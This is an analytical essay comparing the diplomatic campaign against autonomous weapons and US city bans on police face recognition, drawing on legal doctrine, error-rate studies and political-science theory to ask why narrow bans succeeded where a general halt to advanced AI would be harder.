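At first, campaigners against autonomous weapons had no victims to show, whereas landmine campaigners had hospital data and photographs of amputees. Even after armies had used them, autonomous weapons would not leave a characteristic injury. A mine takes off a leg and a blinding laser destroys the retina, but an autonomous weapon might be a gun, a missile or a drone, and its victims would have the same injuries as those of a similar weapon under human control. Observers may be unable to tell whether a drone had an operator. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*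 (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently have now been used in a few conflicts. There may therefore be victims by now, but it remains difficult to prove that a machine selected them.

Autonomous weapons are also not a clear category. Earlier treaties banned kinds of object, such as landmines, which a soldier can usually recognise. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and the same system may perform one task alone and need an operator for the next. Delegates gradually settled on a definition from American policy, which is now the usual one, but it also covers some weapons already in service, such as the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area and attacks targets it finds there. Campaigners therefore had no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons, which made autonomous weapons harder to stigmatise.

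The name "killer robots" both helped and hurt the case for a ban. It was simple and alarming, and newspapers often printed it beside a picture of the Terminator. But it also made the subject sound like science fiction, so opponents could say that CCW delegates were speculating about weapons that did not exist. The label "future weapons" had hurt the first attempt to ban blinding lasers in much the same way.

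It was also not certain that autonomous weapons would break existing law. Even many opponents accept that an army could sometimes use them lawfully, for example at sea with no civilians nearby. The weapons clearly violate the idea that humans must keep meaningful control over the use of force, but states had never made that idea a binding rule. Landmine campaigners could argue that mines by their nature broke an existing rule, while campaigners against autonomous weapons had to argue that the existing rules were not enough. That is a harder case to make to people who are content with the rules.

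This critique has limits. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that comparing three campaigns can't show how much each difference matters, and delegates went on discussing the weapons for years despite the poor fit. People had to imagine the victims of autonomous weapons, as they would have had to imagine the victims of advanced AI. The usual explanation, that narrow bans were thinkable because people could picture who would be hurt, therefore doesn't separate this ban from a general halt. The difference was that imagined civilians shot by machines were covered by a law every delegate knew.

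### Human dignity and human control

Rosert and Sauer proposed a different argument and a different kind of rule. They made the argument in a 2019 article, where they warned that the case based on distinction might not last. If autonomous weapons are wrong because they can't tell soldiers from civilians, the weapons become acceptable once they can. They thought such progress was unlikely but possible, and software has since become much better at interpreting images. They also saw a moral problem, which is that an argument based on the danger to civilians implies that it is fine for a machine to kill soldiers.

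They preferred to argue from human dignity. On this view, a machine that decides to kill someone treats that person as a data point, because it has no conception of what it means to take a life, and this is wrong whether the person is a soldier or a civilian and however good the machine's sensors are. Heyns had made the point in 2013 and others had repeated it, but it had little influence in Geneva. The expert group listed ten possible guiding principles in August 2018, of which half were legal and none mentioned dignity.

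Critics have replied that dignity is too vague a concept for a treaty, and that it makes no difference to a dead person who or what killed him. Rosert and Sauer answer that the laws of war already depend on vague concepts such as "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering". They answer the second objection by arguing that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary, and that a society which no longer has to concern itself with killing may lose its moral restraint. This second answer is more convincing about the society than about the victim. A soldier who steps on a mine also dies without anyone having chosen him, so the objection to arbitrary deaths also seems to apply to some weapons that armies still consider lawful.

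The dignity argument also has a practical drawback, as Rosert and Sauer admit. The CCW deals with humanitarian law, where dignity is a marginal concept. Delegates could discuss autonomous weapons because the subject matched the convention's existing rules, and the dignity argument moves the discussion away from those rules. Rosert and Sauer expected the argument to do better in the General Assembly and with the public, whose objections are mostly visceral.

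One proposal was a treaty imposing a *duty of human control*, which would require people to keep meaningful control over the use of force, whatever the weapon. Negotiators would still have the difficult task of agreeing on what a person must do at each stage of an attack, but they wouldn't have to define a category of weapon to prohibit, which nobody could do. The campaign had begun to adopt this approach by 2019, and most governments at least said they supported it. One reason may be that "meaningful" is vague enough for a state to endorse the principle and maintain that its own weapons already meet it.

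### How opponents used the same law

A government that did not want a treaty could accept everything Human Rights Watch said about distinction and still argue that a ban was unnecessary. It could say that existing law already prohibited using a weapon against people if the weapon couldn't tell a soldier from a civilian, and that there was no reason to ban one that could. It could add that each state already had a duty to review new weapons, and so was supposed to find out which kind it had before using it.

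According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, the United States still largely wants individual states to impose their own controls in line with humanitarian law, and Britain has also appealed to existing law. The American preference has a long history. *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a memorandum to CCW delegates from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes the Pentagon's November 2012 policy as the first any country had published on these weapons. According to the memorandum, the policy generally prohibited their use for five to ten years, but with loopholes.

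Other opponents went further and argued that a ban would damage the laws of war. Lawfare, an American website on national security law, published a reply to *Losing Humanity* that predicted a ban would erode distinction and proportionality, the principles Human Rights Watch wanted to defend. The reasoning behind such objections is that people also kill civilians, out of fear, anger or exhaustion. If machines could one day kill fewer, a ban would force armies to use the more dangerous option.

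That objection is partly sound, but it assumes that the better machine will exist, just as the case for a ban assumed that it won't. Neither side had the evidence to settle the matter in 2012. The problem with relying on existing law alone is that states review their own weapons, seldom publish the reviews and can reach different conclusions about the same technology. A specific rule would help even if autonomous weapons were already illegal, as Sweden had argued about lasers.

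Whichever side was right, both cited the same legal principles. Opponents of a ban therefore had a reason to stay in the talks, since they could argue their case without conceding that a ban was needed. Delegates discussing a general halt to AI would have had no such shared law to argue about.

### From 30 states to 98

Support for a treaty grew slowly. By the spring of 2020, 30 members of the CCW backed the campaign's call for a ban. Most were in the global South, and Austria was the only EU member. Some larger powers seemed sympathetic but did not join them. Germany's governing parties had called for a ban in their coalition agreements since 2013, President Macron of France said he was "dead against" autonomous weapons, and China had hinted from 2018 that it might accept a ban only on their use. Russia doubted that the issue was ready for discussion. Rosert and Sauer noted that Sweden and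 France had led on lasers, Canada on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions, but that no comparable state had come forward to lead on autonomous weapons.

By 2026 the coalition was much broader. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set that year as the deadline for starting negotiations. On 22 October, 50 states including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico called on the November review conference to agree a strict negotiating mandate. An Irish-led group proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, with a draft protocol ready the same year. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted even more support in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The figures of 30 and 98 are not strictly comparable, because a state can support a binding instrument without wanting a complete ban. Even so, they show that a fringe position had become common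 in a convention with 128 members.

The conference went badly from the first day, when Russia blocked the agenda. Løvold, who writes for the newsletter of the advocacy group Lex International, tracked the text of the mandate through the week. The table shows how the text shrank.

| Stage | Mandate under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028; a clear majority in favour |
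| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" proposed instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
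| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The members adopted the last version, with 2028 as the target date. It does not rule out a treaty, but a later meeting would have to decide whether the instrument should be binding, and any member could prevent that. The claim that existing law suffices also influenced the drafts, one of which would have had the protocol mainly "clarify" or "codify" that law and add new rules only "where necessary".

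Accounts of the week agree that Russia made the final refusal. Løvold reports that its delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations, and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also attributes the failure to start formal negotiations to Russia. The American role is less clear. Before the conference the United States, like Russia and Israel, opposed a timetable for a binding instrument, and Løvold writes that American and Russian delegates both spent the week weakening the text. But Russia's refusal meant that the United States never had to decide whether to block the 2:00 version by itself, and it is not clear from the reports whether it would have done so.

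Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she accepted that people could see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate had been watered down. The campaigners have the better case on the substance, because the majority had wanted negotiations and got only more discussion. Yet the members agreed to continue working on the subject until 2028. Existing law and an existing forum had kept governments discussing the subject for more than a decade, but the consensus rule had prevented a treaty.

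The consensus rule is mostly a habit. Rosert and Sauer point out that the CCW does not necessarily require consensus and that its members could in theory vote. They recommended trying a vote before leaving the CCW, because in 2020 they thought an outside process had too little support. By their estimate, a new norm begins to spread rapidly once about a third of all states, including influential ones, accept it. The 98 states of November 2026 are well over a third. When supporters of a cluster munitions ban left the CCW, only 25 states had signed the declaration that preceded their separate talks. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could now follow the same route. A treaty made that way, or by a vote inside the CCW, would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States could stay out.

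## Why could cities ban police use of face recognition?

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to ban police use of face recognition on 14 May 2019, less than four months after Aaron Peskin, one of its members, introduced the ban. By then diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for five years. Cities could ban police face recognition partly because people could picture its victims. This is the usual explanation, but the evidence that victims sway people is weaker than it seems, and the public did not yet know about the victims who are now best known when the first cities acted.

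### Do victims matter?

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink compared international campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women. They found that campaigners did best when the issue was bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially if a short and clear chain of causes linked the harm to someone responsible. Campaigns for legal equality of opportunity also did well.

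Keck and Sikkink argue that campaigns work best on two kinds of issue: bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when a short chain of causes links the harm to whoever is responsible, and legal equality of opportunity. Police use of face recognition fits both. A wrong match can lead to a wrongful arrest in a few steps, and the people most exposed to wrong matches belonged to groups that civil rights law already protected. Advanced AI fitted neither before 2023, since any chain of causes ran through systems that nobody had built. But Keck and Sikkink worked from case studies, which can't measure how much having a victim helps a campaign.

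Psychologists have tried to measure that difference. The *identifiable victim effect* is the tendency to help a specific person more readily than a larger number of people known only as a statistic. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) tested it on 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania. Experimenters paid each person $5 for an unrelated survey, then handed over a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters gave facts about hunger in Africa, while others showed a picture of one little girl with a short description of her. Half the participants first read a short lesson about the effect. Without the lesson, people who read the facts gave $1.17 on average and people who saw the girl gave $2.83. After the lesson, those averages were $1.26 and $1.36, so it made people less generous to the girl without making them noticeably more generous to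 anyone else.

Small and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, more relevant to AI, in which letters for a house-building charity told donors either that a family "has been selected" or that one "will be selected". No donor learned who the family was, yet people gave more when the charity had already chosen it. If that result is reliable, it suggests that a general halt would be much harder to win support for, because the people whom advanced AI might harm are all still undetermined.

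The identifiable victim effect may not be reliable. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 studies and found a correlation of only 0.05, so identifiability explained about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in how much people helped. The effect appeared mainly with a single victim, or in studies with features such as a photograph of a poor child or a request for money. A man arrested by mistake is a single victim, but his case lacks those other features. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records one attempt to repeat the 2006 work, by Maier and colleagues (2024), who found no effect. They also reanalysed Lee and Feeley's studies, saw signs that journals had favoured positive results, and estimated that the true correlation was close to zero.

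These experiments were about donations of a few dollars, so victims may still be useful to a political campaign. A victim can testify or sue, and once a case is public, officials can no longer say the harm is imaginary. Victims can help in these ways even if people feel no more sympathy for an individual than for a statistic. But it is no longer safe to explain the city bans by saying that people naturally respond to individuals.

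### What the tests found

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. The operator usually sets a threshold, and the software reports a match when the similarity score reaches it. A *false positive* is a match between photographs of two different people, and a *false negative* is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives.

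The study that campaigners cited most often, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software that labels a face as male or female, a slightly different task from face recognition. About 80 per cent of the people in one standard test set, and 86 per cent in another, had lighter skin, so software could score well on these sets while doing badly on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist made the final decision on how to classify their skin types. In spring 2017 they ran the photographs through commercial software from three companies.

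| Error rate | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall accuracy was between 88 and 94 per cent, which would have hidden the problem. Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the people in the set but accounted for at least 61 per cent of the errors. To check whether poorer photographs from African parliaments explained this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose pictures were of good quality and included many people of each skin type. They found the same pattern.

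The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, the face recognition system Amazon was selling to police, by searching 25,000 public arrest photographs for every sitting member of Congress (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). The test cost $12.33. The software wrongly matched 28 legislators, including the civil rights leader John Lewis, with people who had been arrested. Nearly 40 per cent of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20 per cent of Congress. Snow called on Congress to put a moratorium on police use of the technology. Some members introduced a bill in June 2020, but it never became law.

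Amazon objected to the settings the ACLU had used. In *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, Wood (2018) replied the next day that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80 per cent, which suited general purposes, and that police should use 99. The ACLU of Northern California answered in *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* that Amazon and an Oregon sheriff's office had published instructions in 2017 for searching arrest photographs with the threshold set at 85. Amazon was surely right that a higher threshold would have removed some of the false matches, but it had not followed its own advice, and nothing obliged police departments to follow it.

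The most thorough study was *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, all from government files such as visa applications and police mugshots. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With the best photographs, the rates were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs were part of the cause. In American mugshots, the rates were highest for American Indians and raised for African Americans and Asians. Women had more false positives than men.

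Grother and colleagues complicated the campaigners' case. They pointed out that some studies widely cited as evidence against face recognition had tested only gender classification. One of these, by Buolamwini and Gebru, had left recognition to future work. Grother and colleagues also found that some of the most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so a city that objected only to biased errors could have bought better software.

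They also explained how detectives often use these systems. In an investigative search, the operator sets the threshold to zero, and the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, however poor the resemblance. If the culprit isn't in the database, all 50 are innocent. A difference between groups in the software's false positive rate then doesn't matter, because the search always returns candidates and an officer has to decide whether any of them is the right person. Studies had found that people are often bad at making that decision. So the NIST results didn't directly measure the risk of wrongful arrest, though they did confirm that the software's false positive rates differed between groups.

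### San Francisco

*San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) traces the city's change of policy to the false arrest of Denise Green, a Black woman. Police stopped Green and held her at gunpoint because an automatic number plate reader, not face recognition, had mistaken her plate for that of a stolen car. Mehrotra dates the arrest to 2014, but it happened in 2009, and a federal appeals court revived her lawsuit in 2014.

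Campaigners used such cases freely. Before the vote, the digital rights group EFF described how officers had held Brian Hofer at gunpoint after a plate reader wrongly flagged his rental car as stolen. Hofer chaired the privacy commission in neighbouring Oakland, so he was also an expert on the policy. Snow had also used a plate-reader case, apparently Green's, to illustrate the danger of face recognition. The analogy was reasonable because officers in each case had trusted a machine's mistake. It also meant supporters of a ban did not have to wait for a wrongful arrest caused by face recognition.

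Most of the ordinance was about surveillance in general. Peskin's fact sheet, *Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance & Facial Recognition Ban*, describes written policies, audits and public oversight of every decision by a city department to seek, obtain or use surveillance technology. The exception was face recognition, which no department could obtain or use. The rules covered the police, the sheriff and the district attorney, but not federal agencies at the airport and the port, businesses or private individuals.

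San Francisco's supervisors passed the ban by 8 votes to 1, as KQED's *San Francisco Bans Police, Municipal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) reports. They did not debate the outright ban that day, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*. The one opponent, Catherine Stefani, said that amendments had not met her concerns about public safety. ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* lists supporters working for civil rights, racial justice, LGBTQ people, immigrants and the homeless. These groups had reasons to distrust police surveillance that were unrelated to error rates.

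VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019) quotes the San Francisco board's finding that the technology's danger to civil rights and liberties "substantially outweighs its purported benefits", and that it would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live free of constant government monitoring. More accurate software might at least partly address the concern about racial injustice, but it would make the monitoring worse, because a system that never makes a mistake can follow everyone. The case for a ban therefore did not depend on the software staying inaccurate, whereas the case against autonomous weapons depended partly on campaigners' argument that machines could not tell soldiers from civilians.

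Other cities could copy the ban almost word for word. The ACLU of Northern California's *Model Legislation for a Ban on Facial Recognition (or Other Surveillance Technology)* contains the same finding about civil rights and leaves blanks for the city's name. A council could adopt it alone or as part of a wider surveillance law, and campaigners could adapt it to a different technology by rewriting the findings. Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a ban in June 2019, followed by Oakland in July, Berkeley in October and Brookline, Massachusetts, in December.

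### When the victims became known

Robert Williams was the first American publicly known to have been wrongly arrested because of a face recognition match. Someone had stolen watches from a Detroit shop in 2018, and police ran a still from the security video through the software, which returned Williams's old driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a set of photographs. In January 2020 officers arrested him on his lawn in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. The New York Times reported the case on 24 June 2020, more than a year after San Francisco's vote.

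Police had wrongly arrested other people earlier because of false face recognition matches, but the public did not yet know about those cases. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks in February 2019, three months before San Francisco's ban, and he spent ten days in jail. The national press did not report his story until December 2020. Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver in July 2019, and newspapers reported it a year later.

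| Period | What became public | Who adopted a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Buolamwini and Gebru on gender classification; the ACLU's test on Congress | Nobody |
| January to May 2019 | Two disputed or foreign cases (below) | San Francisco |
| June to December 2019 | The NIST study, in mid-December | Somerville, Oakland, Berkeley, Brookline |
| January to 23 June 2020 | No confirmed wrongful arrest | Cambridge (Massachusetts), Santa Cruz |
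| 24 June 2020 | Robert Williams | Boston, on the same day |
| July to December 2020 | Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks | Portland (Oregon), Portland (Maine), New Orleans, Madison |

The table lists the better-known bans and omits some smaller towns. Two stories from April 2019 were near exceptions to the pattern. Ousmane Bah, a student, sued Apple, alleging that face recognition in its shops had led to his arrest for thefts he had not committed. Apple denied using face recognition there. In Sri Lanka, the police named Amara Majeed, an American student, as a suspect in the Easter bombings, apparently after a false match, and later apologised. Neither was a clear case of the harm the bans were meant to prevent, which was an American police force arresting the wrong person because of a match.

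The first bans addressed a familiar kind of harm to an identifiable group, mainly Black Americans and other people of colour. Councillors already knew about wrongful arrests and unfair police treatment of Black people. They also knew that the technology was widely used. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2016 Georgetown University investigation, which found that police face recognition networks held pictures of at least 117 million Americans.

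It is hard to say how much the Williams case contributed to the bans that several more cities adopted in the months after June 2020. A Minneapolis police officer had murdered George Floyd in May, huge protests against the police were under way, and three large technology companies had already paused or ended some sales of face recognition software. Boston's councillors had drafted their ban before the case was reported.

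Named victims did not always lead to bans. Detroit's included Williams, Oliver and, in 2023, Porcha Woodruff, whom officers arrested for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. But in September 2020, three months after Williams's story appeared, Detroit's council voted 6 to 3 to extend the contract for the software. San Francisco had banned the technology without a known victim. Williams sued, and in 2024 Detroit settled. The city paid him and agreed that its police would audit their past cases and no longer arrest anyone on the basis of face recognition alone, but the police kept the software.

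### Anti-discrimination law

That outcome is typical of the law that campaigners could use. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a North Carolina power company that required a high-school diploma and general aptitude tests for its better jobs. The rules were the same for everybody, but in 1960 only 12 per cent of Black men in the state had finished high school, compared with 34 per cent of white men, and the company could not show that the requirements had much to do with the work. The court held that such rules could be illegal even if the employer meant no harm. A rule has a *disparate impact* if it treats everyone alike on its face but burdens a protected group more. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that the job requires it. Congress wrote this framework into the employment statute in 1991.

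Since 1978 federal agencies have used the *four-fifths rule* as a rule of thumb to spot disparate impact. They divide the rate at which an employer selects each group by the highest group's rate, and treat a result below 0.8 as evidence of a problem. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply, and the employer hires 60 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black ones. Dividing 40 by 60 gives 0.67, which is below 0.8. The employer would have had to hire at least 48 Black applicants to pass.

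The four-fifths rule works less well for rare errors because it compares rates of the favourable outcome, and most people avoid a false match whatever the colour of their skin. In the ACLU's test of members of Congress, about 90 per cent of members of colour avoided one, against about 96 per cent of the others. The ratio is 0.93, well above the 0.8 needed to pass. But members of colour were falsely matched at about two and a half times the rate of their colleagues. A lawyer would have to use other statistics to show the harm.

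A bigger difficulty was that disparate impact gave private citizens little power over the police. The Supreme Court decided in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that the Constitution forbids only intentional discrimination, so unequal error rates are not enough for a constitutional claim. Police departments that take federal money must also obey Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the Justice Department's regulations under Title VI had long covered disparate impact. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Court ruled that individuals cannot sue under such regulations, which left enforcement to the federal government.

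Even where disparate-impact law applies, it tends to lead to repairs, because once someone measures a gap, the defendant must justify or reduce it. New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools, for example, requires employers to commission a yearly audit and publish each group's selection ratios, but a poor ratio does not by itself take a tool off the market. Pressure of this kind can improve software quickly. In a paper published in January 2019, four months before San Francisco's ban, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the three *Gender Shades* companies and found that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 per cent to about 1.5. NIST has continued to measure the differences between groups, and its *FRTE Demographics* carries results as recent as March 2025. An advocate who relied on disparate impact alone would have had a strong argument for fixing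 the software, but their argument for banning it would have weakened as the software improved.

### Biometric privacy law

Illinois had a stricter law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A company must tell people in writing and get their written consent before it collects a scan of their face or a fingerprint. People whose rights the company violates can sue for $1,000 if it was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs need not prove any further injury, such as an arrest or a lost job. This removes much of the difficulty of showing who was harmed.

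Payouts under Illinois's biometric privacy law became large because one company can scan millions of faces. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over its photo-tagging feature. But the law lets companies scan faces if they get consent, and it exempts state and local government, so nobody could use it to sue a police department for running searches. The ACLU did use it to sue one supplier, Clearview AI, which had built a search engine from billions of photographs taken from the internet without permission. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private businesses in the country access to its database, and to stop serving Illinois police for five years. The settlement was about as close as the law came to a ban, but it applied only to Clearview.

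### The power to refuse a purchase

A city council pays for the police department, approves large contracts and makes rules for city staff, so it could decline to buy face recognition simply because it thought the technology did more harm than good, even if using it was legal. San Francisco's supervisors could act by majority vote, without the plaintiff, injury and legal standard that a court would have needed.

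Cities also had a type of law to attach the ban to. The student newspaper Golden Gate Xpress lists Santa Clara, Davis, Berkeley, Oakland, Palo Alto and the regional rail system BART as having similar surveillance ordinances that Hofer had helped to draft. Elected officials there had already claimed the right to decide what surveillance equipment their staff could have. Once a council reviews each item separately, refusing one outright is a small further step. This resembles the landmine campaigners' technique of grafting, except that the face recognition ban grew out of a procedure rather than a moral norm.

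San Francisco closed a loophole in purchasing rules, which can miss equipment that police get without spending the city's money. According to the Tenth Amendment Center (2019), a group that campaigns to limit federal power, departments needed the board's approval even to apply for a grant or to accept surveillance technology as a gift. The ban on face recognition also covered access, so the police could not get around it by using a system somebody else owned.

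No council had comparable power over AI development. Cities did not fund the research or employ the researchers, and could at most have refused to buy the results. San Francisco's ban did not stop any company from developing face recognition, nor did the city ask any to stop. The supervisors were acting as a customer, which is much easier than acting as a regulator and telling an industry to stop.

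### The 2025 executive order

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give up disparate-impact enforcement as far as the law allows. He argued that this kind of liability pushes employers to take race into account to avoid lawsuits, and so causes the discrimination it is meant to prevent. Supporters of the doctrine reply that without it, an employer can keep a pointless barrier as long as nobody can prove a bad motive.

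The agencies complied within months. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about discrimination at work, decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In December the Justice Department repealed the parts of its Title VI regulations that covered disparate impact. The *Sandoval* ruling had left federal agencies as the only enforcers of those rules, so the repeal removed the main federal route for challenging a police department whose software makes more mistakes with Black faces without having to prove intent to discriminate.

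An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact suits themselves. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed older job applicants to pursue a joint claim that AI screening tools made by the software company Workday had put them at a disadvantage. States can also set their own rules, and that October California regulations applying the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems took effect. San Francisco's ban did not depend on federal enforcement. Some cities and states later loosened or repealed their bans by their own votes, mostly before the order and under pressure over crime.

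## What did restraint cost those who were asked to accept it?

According to the usual explanation, narrow bans imposed little burden because those who had to accept one gave up only a single product or programme. San Francisco's ban fits this well. The city's police department said it had stopped testing face recognition in 2017, two years before the vote, so the supervisors were banning something officers said they did not use. Other bans imposed a heavier burden, and a ban can also become more burdensome after people have accepted it. If the burden matters as much as the explanation suggests, bans that impose little should meet little organised resistance, and bans that become burdensome should come under attack.

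### Who pays and who resists

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson predicted who would fight a policy by looking at how it distributes costs and benefits, as Gustavsson (1980) explains in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*. A cost is *concentrated* if it falls on a small group, such as one industry or one town, and *diffuse* if many people each bear a little of it. Benefits can also be concentrated or diffuse, which gives four combinations.

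| Costs | Benefits | Wilson's name | What tends to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Two organised sides strike a bargain and keep trying to renegotiate it |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Client politics | A small group quietly wins a favour, and those who pay for it hardly notice |
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Entrepreneurial politics | An organised minority resists, and a politician or campaigner has to make the policy a public cause |
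| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | There is little organised conflict, and ideas about the proper role of the state matter most |

A small group with a lot to lose will hire lobbyists and go to court, while people who each stand to gain a little may not follow the debate. Such a group can still lose, as car manufacturers did in the 1960s when the US Congress passed safety laws over their well-organised objections. Wilson observed that proposals of this kind usually focus on an evil, which their sponsors try to personify in a company or a victim. The sponsors seldom compromise, because they win support through moral appeal.

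Most of the narrow bans on AI belong in Wilson's entrepreneurial category. A ban on police face recognition imposes costs on police departments and their suppliers, and it benefits anyone the software might track or misidentify. A ban on autonomous weapons imposes costs on a few military powers and their arms makers. Wilson's scheme predicts that the groups bearing these costs will organise to resist, and will resist more the more they have to give up. A general halt would have been harder to achieve. It would have imposed a heavy, concentrated cost on AI companies, chipmakers and their investors, and a diffuse one on everybody who expected to use better software, in return for protection from a danger that most people had never considered.

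Gustavsson pointed out that Wilson did not say what the costs in his scheme should be measured against. His example was Swedish income tax. If the government cuts the marginal rate for people earning between 50,000 and 60,000 kronor from 65 to 60 per cent, those people still pay more than they would without an income tax, but the politicians debating the cut see it as a benefit to a few people at the majority's expense. The same ambiguity affects a general halt. People could keep every AI product they already had, so compared with the present, a halt takes away very little. The loss looks large only when compared with the growth that companies and governments were expecting, which is the comparison they made.

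### Carve-outs

Advocates of a narrow ban can reduce the sacrifice it requires by exempting whoever would otherwise lead the opposition. The laser protocol let armies keep their range-finders and guided bombs, and San Francisco's ordinance did not apply to businesses or federal agencies.

The city soon found that its ordinance had accidentally forbidden departments to obtain the city-owned iPhones many employees carried, because the phones unlock by recognising the owner's face. In December 2019 the supervisors amended it to allow devices with built-in face recognition, provided that staff needed them for other features and had no good alternative. The exemption took away nothing the ban's supporters cared about, so nobody had to reopen the argument about police surveillance.

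An advocate of a general halt could offer companies much less. A halt could have exempted products already on sale, small systems, or safety work, but not the next, more capable system, which the companies most wanted to build.

### The company pauses of June 2020

Three large technology companies restricted their sales of face recognition within four days in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder. On 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition or analysis software, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Two days later Amazon barred the police from using its system, Rekognition, for a year, which it hoped "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules" (*We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*). On 11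 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that his company would not sell the technology to American police departments "until we have a national law in place", as Reason (2020) reported.

IBM, Microsoft and Amazon do not appear to have given up much money. Reuters' *IBM exits facial recognition business, calls for police reform* (2020) describes IBM's decision, reached over several months, to leave a business that reportedly brought in no significant revenue. Smith said that Microsoft was not selling face recognition to American police anyway. Amazon did not publish its revenue from police customers, but it had very few of them. Pisani and O'Brien (2020), in *Amazon bans police use of face recognition technology for a year*, quote Clare Garvie, a Georgetown University researcher whose search of public records found only two American agencies using or testing Rekognition. One of those,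 the Orlando police, had decided against it. Garvie called Amazon's decision an important symbolic step by a company that was "not a major player". Many police forces bought from less famous suppliers such as NEC, Idemia and Cognitec, which had more to lose and went on selling.

| Company | Terms in June 2020 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | No more "general purpose" face recognition; no end date | Signed a British government contract in 2023 that includes face matching for the police |
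| Amazon | No police use of Rekognition for one year | Extended indefinitely in 2021 and still in force in May 2026 |
| Microsoft | No sales to US police until Congress passes a national law | Still in force; Microsoft restricted some police uses worldwide in 2024 |

IBM's promise had no end date, but it was the first to come into question. Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the company had signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a national biometrics system. The early work was on fingerprints. Face matching would follow, first for immigration and then for the police. The software would compare one person's photograph with a whole database, which IBM had described in September 2020 as the type of face recognition most likely to serve mass surveillance or racial profiling. IBM denied any conflict with its promise, saying that the British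 system was not "general purpose" and could not take in video, which watching a crowd would normally require. The denial is consistent with the wording of Krishna's letter, though few people who read it in 2020 would have expected the contract.

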